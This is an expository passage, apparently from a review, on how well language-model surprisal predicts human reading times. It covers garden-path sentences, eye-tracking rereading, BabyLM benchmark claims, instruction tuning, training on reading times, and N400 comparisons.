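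Very slow key presses can inflate an average, so Huang and colleagues also analysed the logarithms of the reading times. This roughly halved the observed slowdowns, but they were still 3 to 27 times as large as predicted, depending on the construction. The predicted slowdowns were nearly the same for all three garden-path types, although one type slowed readers three times as much as another. Surprisal was also limited in predicting which sentences within a type were hardest. It did best for sentences with a missing *that*, where it explained slightly more than half of the variation not due to noise.

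Answers to the comprehension questions suggest that something besides improbability is involved. After reading *The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm*, participants were asked whether the girl fed the lamb. She didn't (someone fed the lamb to her), but more than half of the answers were wrong. Many readers evidently slowed down at *remained* without ever finding the right structure. Grammatical errors such as *the doctors stops* slowed people by only 57 ms, less than any of the garden-path types, even though no reading makes them grammatical. Huang and colleagues suggest that participants may have blamed a typo or their own faulty memory for these errors, and so had no structure to repair.

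### Going forward and going back

A slow key press can mean that a reader had trouble either recognising a word or fitting it into the sentence, so Timkey and colleagues used eye-tracking to separate the two. They used Huang and colleagues' experimental sentences, with fillers from the Provo corpus, and analysed data from 368 native English speakers.

They tested 409 sets of surprisals so that a failure would be unlikely to reflect the quirks of one model. The sources included GPT-2, 152 saved copies of Pythia models, Mamba models, over a hundred LSTMs, networks that build an explicit grammatical structure, and models that forget some of the context at random. They analysed in detail the model from each family that best fitted reading times on the fillers.

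Timkey and colleagues then divided the readings of each word by where the eyes went next. They counted the first-pass duration as forward reading time if the eyes moved on to the right, and the go-past duration as regressive go-past time if the eyes went back. They also measured how often readers went back. The table shows the garden-path effects averaged over the three types of sentence, alongside the largest effect that any of the chosen models predicted.

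| Measure | Observed, critical word | Predicted | Observed, next word | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of going back | 92% higher | 8% higher | 102% higher | 21% higher |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The percentages are relative. If readers went back from the critical word 10 percent of the time in the easier sentences, they would go back about 19 percent of the time in the difficult ones. The best prediction for the difficult sentences would be just under 11 percent. Even before going back, readers spent an extra 51 ms on the critical word, compared with a predicted 6 ms.

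When readers moved forward, GPT-2 predicted an effect of 12 ms, close to the observed 17 ms. However, the 95 percent interval for the observed effect runs from 6 to 27 ms, so the true effect could be half the predicted one or more than twice as large. GPT-2 clearly underpredicted the effect on the word after the critical one in sentences that omitted *who was*, where forward reading time rose by 33 ms, three times the prediction. Still, a statistical comparison of the two hypotheses favoured the one in which surprisal accounts for the whole forward effect.

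Readers who moved straight on may have been mostly those who had not committed to the wrong structure or didn't notice the problem. If so, surprisal predicted the forward times because the sentence worked like an ordinary one on those occasions. Timkey and colleagues similarly conclude that the large slowdown occurs only when the reader fails to fit the word into the sentence.

Language models can also underestimate the difficulty of sentences that aren't misleading. *The bus driver who the kids followed* is harder to read than *the bus driver who followed the kids*, though neither has a second reading that a later word rules out. Forward reading time at *the* was 17 ms longer in the harder version, close to GPT-2's prediction of 14 ms. But readers went back from *kids* to earlier words 154 percent more often, while the largest predicted increase was 24 percent.

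### Could a different conversion factor close the gap?

Timkey and colleagues calculated how much surprisal would be needed to explain the rereading. They used the most favourable figures available. For the conversion factor they took 12.4 ms per bit, the upper end of the uncertainty range for the largest coefficient any model produced. For the effect to explain, they took 419 ms, the lower bound for regressive go-past time at the word after the critical one. The difference in surprisal between the two versions would then have to be

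419 / 12.4 ≈ 34 bits

Elsewhere they put the lower bound at 441 ms, which would require about 36 bits. But the model with the coefficient of 12.4 ms per bit gave no word in the experimental sentences more than 25 bits. Even if the critical word had the full 25 bits in the difficult version and were completely certain in the easier one, the predicted effect would be 25 × 12.4 = 310 ms, still too small.

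This calculation assumes that every bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Hoover and colleagues have argued that the time added per bit rises steeply for very surprising words. If so, a straight line fitted to easy sentences would underestimate the effect on difficult ones. Timkey and colleagues tested this without assuming any particular curve. They sorted the critical words of the ambiguous sentences into four groups by surprisal, then found filler words in the same surprisal ranges and at similar positions in their sentences.

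For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal from GPT-2, regressive go-past time on the following word averaged 802 ms in the fillers and 1,840 ms in the garden-path sentences. It was longer in the garden-path sentences in every group, and word length and frequency didn't explain the difference. Any rule that converts surprisal into reading time has to give similar times to words with similar surprisal, so it must predict too much rereading in the fillers or too little in the garden-path sentences. The other model families gave similar results.

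This comparison rules out a single rising function of these models' surprisals, but not a function of readers' own expectations, which could differ from every model's. Van Schijndel and Linzen acknowledge that it may be impossible to refute surprisal theory completely for this reason. Someone could always build a model that detects each type of garden-path sentence and lowers the probability of the critical word by the right amount. To avoid this circularity, they recommend choosing models by other criteria, such as how well the models predict text.

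Timkey and colleagues found that models with more parameters or more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, so by that criterion better models make the problem worse. Random forgetting didn't noticeably help either. Huang and colleagues had expected it to reduce the predicted effects, because a reader with an uncertain memory of the sentence could assume there had been a comma after *attacked*, which would make *remained* unsurprising.

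Another possible remedy is to use surprisals from a model's inner layers, which often fit ordinary reading better than those from the last layer. Timkey and colleagues didn't test this, but they point out that early layers have mainly improved the fit to early measures of reading, which the last layer already fits fairly well on garden-path sentences. Later layers fit late measures better, but their surprisals are probably too similar to the last layer's to explain the rereading.

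### Do models keep too many readings open?

Another reply is that surprisal theory is right but language models are less limited than people. A model may keep both readings of an ambiguous sentence open, while a person keeps only the more likely one and is very surprised when it turns out to be wrong.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that just before *was*, the correct reading of the sentence about the instructor has a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9, and that *was* has a probability of 0.2 under the correct reading and 1/100,000 under the wrong one. With both readings open, the overall probability of *was* is almost exactly 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is a surprisal of 5.6 bits. With only the wrong reading open, its surprisal is 16.6 bits. In the version with the comma, which allows only the correct reading, it is 2.3 bits. Dropping the correct reading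 therefore raises the garden-path effect from 3.3 to 14.3 bits.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, worked out what happens if readers keep a small random sample of possible interpretations and redraw it as the sentence goes on. The correct interpretation's share of the sample then fluctuates by chance, which raises surprisal on average. For example, a share that is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half averages 0.1, but its average surprisal is 3.5 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a steady 0.1. The garden-path effect is larger when the sample is smaller. It also grows with the length of the ambiguous stretch, because each redrawing adds more chance variation.

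In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested whether limiting the number of readings of a sentence kept open at once could produce effects as large as the human ones. Nobody can directly set how many readings GPT-2 keeps open, so they trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. At each word, each network keeps only a fixed number of the most probable structures. They varied this number from 1 to 1,000 and compared the predictions with Huang and colleagues' reading times.

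Keeping fewer structures did increase the predicted garden-path effects, which were largest when the networks kept about 2 to 10. (With only one, the networks analysed even the easier sentences badly, so the two versions differed less.) But the predictions remained far below the observed slowdowns at every setting. The researchers then forced the networks into the wrong reading by removing every structure compatible with the correct one. This increased the predicted effects further, but they were still much too small.

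The forced condition shows that the choice of readings isn't the main problem. Even with only the wrong reading available, the networks gave the critical word too high a probability, although that reading makes it ungrammatical. Random sampling probably wouldn't help, since it too only changes which readings are available. The human effect is also so large that it's doubtful any realistic probability would be low enough. In the sentences missing *who was*, readers took over 300 ms longer across the critical word and the next two. At about 2 ms per bit, a slowdown that large would require about 150 bits.

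The networks also fitted reading times on the ordinary filler sentences better when they kept more structures, though keeping more than about 25 helped little. If people had a fixed limit on how many structures they keep, the same setting should have given the best fit on both kinds of sentence.

The older two-stage view could explain the rest of the slowdown. It holds that readers pursue one or a few structures, and when a word fits none of them, they have to repair a structure or build a new one. Rereading would be part of that work. The eye-movement results fit this view well, but they don't show what the repair consists of or why it takes as long as it does. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen suggest that a language model could still supply part of such an account, since a sudden rise in surprisal could be the signal that starts the repair.

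### What this means for benchmarks built on ordinary text

A high score on Dundee or Provo is evidence that a model's probabilities predict ordinary, mostly uninterrupted reading, but not that they predict what happens when a reader loses track of a sentence's structure. Timkey and colleagues tested this directly. They selected the model from each family that best fit ordinary sentences, and none of the selected models came close to predicting rereading.

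A model's ranking on ordinary text also doesn't reliably predict its ranking on difficult sentences. The two rankings sometimes agree, since larger models tend to fit ordinary reading worse and also predict smaller garden-path effects. But among the neural network grammars, those that kept more structures fit ordinary sentences better and made less human-like garden-path predictions.

Benchmarks are usually based on first-pass duration, which hides the problem further because it omits rereading, the behaviour that surprisal predicts worst. Go-past duration includes some rereading, but a score averaged over all the words of an ordinary text would still give little weight to the few that cause a misreading.

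Benchmark organisers could add matched pairs of sentences and report the predicted slowdown as a share of the observed one, separately for readers who move forward and those who go back. Huang and colleagues' sentences and reading times are public, as are Timkey and colleagues' eye-tracking data. GPT-2 would score about 4 percent (7.1 / 202) on the sentences missing *who was*, and about 71 percent (12 / 17) on forward reading time at the critical word, averaged over the three types.

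A low score on such a test wouldn't necessarily mean the language model is at fault. If repair is a separate process, even a model with the reader's exact expectations would underpredict rereading, because the time spent on repair doesn't depend on how probable the word was. Organisers would then learn more by adding a repair process to the regression and comparing how well each model's surprisals predict reading times alongside it than by rewarding models for assigning lower probabilities to the critical word.

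## Does a better fit show better language understanding?

On current evidence, a better fit to reading times doesn't show better language understanding. Language models that do better on tests of grammar and comprehension often fit reading times worse, and training a model on reading times improves its fit but slightly lowers its scores on other tests. Researchers who measure this fit usually make a weaker claim, either that a well-fitting model's predictions resemble a reader's or only that its probabilities are useful for studying reading.

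### What researchers claim

BabyLM's organisers, Charpentier and colleagues, describe a model as more human-like the more closely its surprisals correlate with reading times. After adding reading and the other human-likeness tasks in 2025, they wrote that they could "more confidently" say that the challenge's best methods produce better cognitive models of language processing. A cognitive model is supposed to represent how people process language, which is a stronger requirement than processing it equally well.

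Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, defend models trained on about as much language as a person encounters, and describe two uses for them. The first is to study how children learn language. Some linguists argue that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate knowledge. If a model with no built-in grammar learned the same rules from the same amount of language, this would show that the rules are learnable in principle. A model trained on trillions of words can't show this, because its training data includes evidence that no child gets. The second use is to estimate word probabilities for testing theories such as surprisal theory. They argue that very large models are worse for this purpose, because such models memorise long passages and fit reading times poorly.

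The reading-time evidence favours models smaller than today's leading ones, but not specifically models trained on a human amount of text. Pythia models fit reading times best after training on far more text than BabyLM allows. A model trained on a human amount of text can also learn from it very differently from a person. The winner of the first BabyLM Challenge went through its training text hundreds of times, and Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the entries don't yet learn through cognitively plausible mechanisms.

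The claim that model probabilities are a useful instrument is weaker than the claim that models understand language, because it only requires the probabilities to be good enough. Wilcox (2025), in the seminar talk *Going Beyond “Humanlike”*, presents it as a middle ground in which researchers use models to test and refine theories about people. This position lies between that of researchers who treat a trained language model as a linguistic theory in its own right and that of sceptics who object that probability isn't grammaticality or that the models can't understand meaning. Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth, in *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*, describe surprisal as the dominant measure for explaining differences in comprehension difficulty.

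Some researchers think that even this use has limits. *Clozing the Gap* points out that language models get their probabilities purely from statistical inference, with no explicit connection to how a reader builds a sentence's structure. It cites a 2025 paper by the psycholinguist Adrian Staub to support the view that this restricts how much of human language processing the models can account for. Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's surprising about surprisal*, use simulations to illustrate why surprisal predicts human data so well and why relying on it alone can mislead researchers about the mechanisms of comprehension.

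The idea that the score measures understanding comes partly from how leaderboards present it. BabyLM's overall average, for example, combines the human-likeness total with scores on grammar, world knowledge and question answering. So a model can move up the ranking by fitting reading times better, as if this were one more language skill.

### When ability rises and the fit doesn't

If the score measures understanding, models that understand more should fit better. Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow (2023), in *Large GPT-like Models are Bad Babies*, tested this with models of 24 sizes, varying the number of layers from 1 to 24 and the layer width from 192 to 1,536. They trained each model for five passes over the same 100 million words from BabyLM and averaged the results over three random starting points.

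They distinguish formal competence, which is knowing what is grammatical, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done. They tested formal competence mainly with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. They tested functional competence with GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A third test, MSGS, checks whether a model generalises from grammatical features rather than superficial ones. They then calculated each model's fit to self-paced reading times from Natural Stories.

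| Test | Rank correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.88 |
| GLUE | 0.77 |
| MSGS | 0.71 |
| Fit to reading times | about −0.51 |

The paper prints the last value as −51.39, which must be a misprint. Larger models did better on all three language tests but fitted reading times worse, and the second-smallest model fitted them best. The grammar result is the most reliable of the three, because Steuer and colleagues found training on GLUE unstable. Their regression also left out spillover, which is large in self-paced reading, so the exact size of the decline in fit is uncertain. They note that the 2020 study by Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues also did not find a relationship between fit to reading times and grammatical generalisation.

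Another way to make a model more capable is instruction tuning, extra training that teaches it to respond to requests, often using human ratings of its answers. Kuribayashi and colleagues thought it might make a model's expectations more human-like, since it involves human preferences. They compared seven tuned models with their untuned versions, or, for GPT-3.5, with a GPT-3 model. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood from surprisal, evidently in thousandths of a nat per word.

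| Model | Dundee, untuned | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, untuned | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 | 9.93 | 9.35 | 6.45 | 5.30 |
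| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 | 9.93 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 5.83 |

The score rose in 8 of these 14 comparisons and fell in 6. Kuribayashi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with two measures of the model's uncertainty in place of surprisal, for the models where this was possible. With those included, the score rose in 15 of 34 comparisons and fell in 19, so instruction tuning had no consistent effect. None of the tuned models scored close to the smallest GPT-2, which scored 15.23 on Dundee and 15.61 on Natural Stories.

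Kuribayashi and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison. Tuning usually made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and among untuned models, worse prediction goes with a better fit. The tuned models should then have fit better, but 32 of the 34 results fell below the trend line for untuned models. For example, tuning doubled the perplexity of the smallest Llama 2 on Dundee from 76 to 153. The tuned Llama scored 8.97 for fit, while an untuned OPT model with a perplexity of 151 scored 9.52. The paper's significance test assumes the 34 results are independent, but they come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0000001 suggests.

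Tuning arguably changes how a model uses its knowledge more than how much it understands. The tuning result is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that a better fit shows better understanding than Steuer and colleagues' result, in which larger models had higher grammar scores but a worse fit.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried to make tuned models behave like readers by giving them instructions. They placed one of nine prompts before each sentence, such as a request to complete it as simply as possible or with the most difficult vocabulary. In two of the prompts, they told the model that people predict words less well than language models do, and asked it to continue the sentence as a person would. The prompts that worked well were consistent with the theory that readers often settle for a rough, "good-enough" interpretation, but the resulting surprisals still fitted reading times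 worse than those of smaller untuned models. When the researchers asked the models directly how hard each word would be to process, the answers predicted reading times less well than the models' probabilities did.

### Training a model to raise its score

In all these studies, researchers changed a model's size or training and then measured the fit. Kiegeland and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 to fit reading times and then measured how its other abilities changed.

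Their method fits a regression to a batch of words, predicting first-pass durations from surprisal, frequency and length. It then adjusts the language model's weights to reduce the remaining squared error, and repeats the process with new batches. An optional penalty, based on relative entropy, keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 on each of three corpora: Dundee, Provo and ZuCo, which consists of sentences from Wikipedia and film reviews. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood on held-out sentences from the same corpus, in thousandths of a nat per word.

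| Model and corpus | Before training | After, no penalty | After, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Dundee | 7.8 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 Small, Provo | 21.4 | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-2 Small, ZuCo | 14.1 | 22.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, Dundee | 6.3 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, Provo | 16.7 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, ZuCo | 11.7 | 21.2 | 15.8 |

The figures after training are somewhat optimistic, because Kiegeland and colleagues checked the models on the test sentences every 50 steps and used the highest values. But training on random reading times produced little or no improvement, and models trained on one corpus also improved on the others, by 2 to 37 percent when trained without the penalty. So the models had learned something general about reading times.

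The models became worse at other things. Perplexity generally rose as the fit improved, and the penalty limited both changes. Accuracy fell slightly on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, which people can easily guess only if they have read the whole passage. The models' writing often became more repetitive. After training on Provo without the penalty, the share of distinct words in GPT-2 Large's text fell from 85 to 69 percent.

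If a higher score meant better understanding, raising it should not have had these effects. But the experiment doesn't prove that fit and ability conflict, because training a model on a narrow set of sentences can damage its other abilities whatever the goal, and Provo supplied only about 1,100 words of training text. A useful control would be to train a model on random reading times and then measure its accuracy on BLiMP and LAMBADA. If accuracy fell by as much, the cause would be the narrow training, not the better fit.

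The results also show why the score would be a poor training target for making a model's expectations more human-like. The method rewards any change in surprisal that helps predict reading times. Its regression has no spillover terms, so a model could raise its score by giving a word more surprisal whenever the previous word was difficult. During training, the coefficient for surprisal tended to rise while the one for word length fell, which suggests that surprisal may have taken over part of the effect of length. In a separate run on first-fixation durations in the Dundee corpus, GPT-2 Large's score rose from 0.8 to 12.1, with large differences between random seeds. It seems unlikely that training on about 1,000 sentences made the model's expectations so much more human-like.

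Kiegeland and colleagues hope that models trained this way will allow more precise tests of psychological theories. But the training assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so these models can't provide independent evidence of that relationship.

### The positive correlation in BabyLM

In the 2025 BabyLM results, however, Charpentier and colleagues found that entries with higher scores on language tasks also had higher human-likeness scores in every track except Strict-Small. This could mean that more capable models are more human-like, at least when the training text is limited.

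A rough check using their main results table gives a correlation of about 0.49 between the two scores for the 11 entries and baselines in the Strict track. Without one entry that scored lowest on both, it falls to about 0.18. The correlation for the 11 in Strict-Small is about −0.41. The image track had a single entry, so its correlation is based on that entry and the organisers' baselines.

Even a strong correlation between language scores and the human-likeness total would be little evidence about reading times, because they contribute so little to that total. To test whether more able models in BabyLM also fit reading times better, the organisers would have to correlate the language scores with the reading score alone.

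### Brain responses favour different models

A model might resemble readers without understanding more, and whether it resembles them depends on which human measurement researchers use. In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) used Pythia models to predict reading times in four datasets and the N400, a brain response that is larger for less expected words, in nine. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included copies saved during training.

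| Signal | During the first 2 billion tokens of training | With more training after that | Larger models after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Fit improves | Fit gets worse | Fit worse |
| N400 | Poor fit, no change | Fit improves | Fit better |

Among Pythia models trained on more than two billion tokens, researchers looking for the most human-like one would choose a small model with little further training if they used reading times, but a large model trained as much as possible if they used the N400. The N400 trends are statistically stronger (p ≤ 0.0001, against about 0.03 for reading times). In an earlier comparison by Michaelov and colleagues, larger models also generally fitted better on four of six N400 datasets.

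Michaelov and Bergen also followed the models' performance on language benchmarks. During the first two billion tokens, the models improved most at simple next-word prediction. After that, they kept improving at producing text that makes sense. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times may reflect more superficial word statistics, while the N400 reflects more of a word's meaning. On this interpretation, a model's reading-time score can fall while its language understanding improves.

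Not everyone considers reading times superficial. SFB 1102's *Neurobehavioural Correlates of Surprisal in Online Comprehension*, a project at Saarland University, treats them as a sign of "comprehension-centric" surprisal, which is based on expectations from world knowledge as well as language experience. It links this surprisal to the P600, a brain response that comes later than the N400.

The contrast between reading times and the N400 may also partly reflect differences in the texts. N400 experiments typically measure the response to one word in each sentence, chosen so that the words vary in how well they fit the context, while the reading times came from nearly every word of ordinary texts. Larger models may therefore fit the N400 better partly because the sentences depend more on meaning. The datasets also differ in size. Six of the nine N400 datasets have only 192 to 672 test items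 each, while Michaelov and colleagues used 38,186 from Dundee. Recording eye movements and brain responses from the same people as they read the same texts would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the text.

The cloze task, the most direct measure of human prediction, raises a similar problem. Language models' probabilities predict processing effort better than people's guesses do, so a model can score higher than the human expectations it is supposed to resemble. *Clozing the Gap* argues that researchers need to establish whether the models do better "for the right reasons". Part of their advantage comes from finer measurement of rare words, but they also distinguish between words with similar meanings, and it is unclear whether readers' predictions are as precise. Oh and Linzen likewise hold that language models can serve as cognitive models only if their word predictions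 align with people's.

### Do reading times reflect the wider text?

A good fit can tell us about comprehension of a whole text only if reading times depend on more than the last word or two. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* provides the best evidence that they do. With GPT-2, the fit was usually best when the model received the preceding 500 to 1,000 tokens, far more than a sentence.

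Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues then tested which words benefited by comparing the smallest GPT-2 given 2 tokens of context with the same model given up to 1,023. The longer context lowered surprisal for every class of word, but it improved the fit mainly on nouns and verbs, which carry much of the information about who did what. Determiners such as *the* showed no significant gain. Names had the largest fall in surprisal but no significant improvement in fit. This is consistent with Oh and Linzen's suggestion that models retain names readers have forgotten, although the results for names varied widely between datasets.

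The main experiment concerned coreference, where different expressions refer to the same person or thing. Most readers of *Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl …* take the girl to be Sue, which narrows down what may come next. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues replaced repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns, so that the model had less information about coreference. They then used its surprisals to predict the reading times of people who had read the original text.

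After replacements such as *her* for *Sue*, the advantage of a long context shrank by 20 to 40 percent, substantially more than after a baseline change to the text. Reading times therefore seem to reflect the reader's knowledge of who or what the text is about, which is evidence against the idea that they depend almost entirely on short word sequences. The size of the effect is less certain, because these replacements also remove repeated words, and repetition alone helps a model predict.

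This finding supports using language models as tools for studying how people read. Researchers can remove one kind of information from a model's context to estimate how much readers use that information, even if the model's mechanisms differ from the readers'. The finding doesn't support ranking models by understanding, because each comparison used the same model with different contexts.

### Effort is not understanding

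Reading time doesn't show whether a person understood what they read. A reader can move quickly through a sentence because it is easy or because they have stopped paying attention. Slowing down sometimes helps them work out the right meaning, but in Huang and colleagues' study, more than half of the answers about one type of garden-path sentence were still wrong. Someone looking for one fact also reads differently from someone reading the whole article. The usual regression contains no information about what readers understood, so the score can't distinguish these cases.

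Surprisal has the same limitation, because a word's probability doesn't show how much the word changes the meaning of a sentence. For example, a misspelled word can be extremely improbable without changing what the reader takes the sentence to mean, and a common word such as *not* can reverse the meaning even when it is fairly predictable.

The same words can also be difficult for a person and a model for different reasons. A person may take longer to read a rare word because it is harder to recognise, while a model gives it high surprisal because it seldom appeared in the training text. Goodkind and Bicknell's bigram model used only the previous word to predict the next, so it couldn't represent who did what to whom in a sentence. Its gain in fit was still 53 percent of their best model's.

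The score also uses only the probabilities a model gives to the words that actually appear. In the Provo passage containing "cars still buried and streets still", 7 percent of people guessed the next word, *blocked*. Suppose two language models also give *blocked* a probability of 0.07, which is a surprisal of about 3.8 bits. One gives most of the remaining probability to *closed* and *covered*, as people did, while the other gives it to *Tuesday* and *of*. This word contributes equally to both models' scores, although only the first model's predictions are sensible. Over a long text, the second model would usually do worse, because *closed* and *covered* do sometimes appear in such places. But smaller differences in the probabilities models give to words that don't appear could still go undetected.

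One can reply that if a model had the same difficulties as people across many signals and constructions, the match would be hard to explain by coincidence. If a model that works nothing like a reader has a one-in-five chance of matching people on any given test, its chance of matching them on all of five independent tests is 1 in 3,125. This is a good argument for testing models on reading times, brain responses, cloze answers and difficult sentences together.

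However, this argument holds only if the tests are independent. If word frequency alone could produce all five matches, passing all five tests provides no more evidence than passing one. Researchers would have to include cases where frequency, short word sequences and comprehension lead to different predictions, such as a familiar phrase that is surprising only because of something several paragraphs earlier.

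So far, no model passes such a set of tests. The Pythia models that best fit the N400 aren't the ones that best fit reading times, and Timkey and colleagues found that even the models they chose for their fit to ordinary sentences greatly underpredicted rereading. A single model might still match more signals if a different inner layer were used for each, since early layers tend to fit ordinary reading and late ones tend to fit the task of choosing each next word. But with dozens of layers to choose from, some would match by chance. A convincing test would choose the layer for each signal using one set of texts and readers, then check its predictions on new texts, readers and sentence types.
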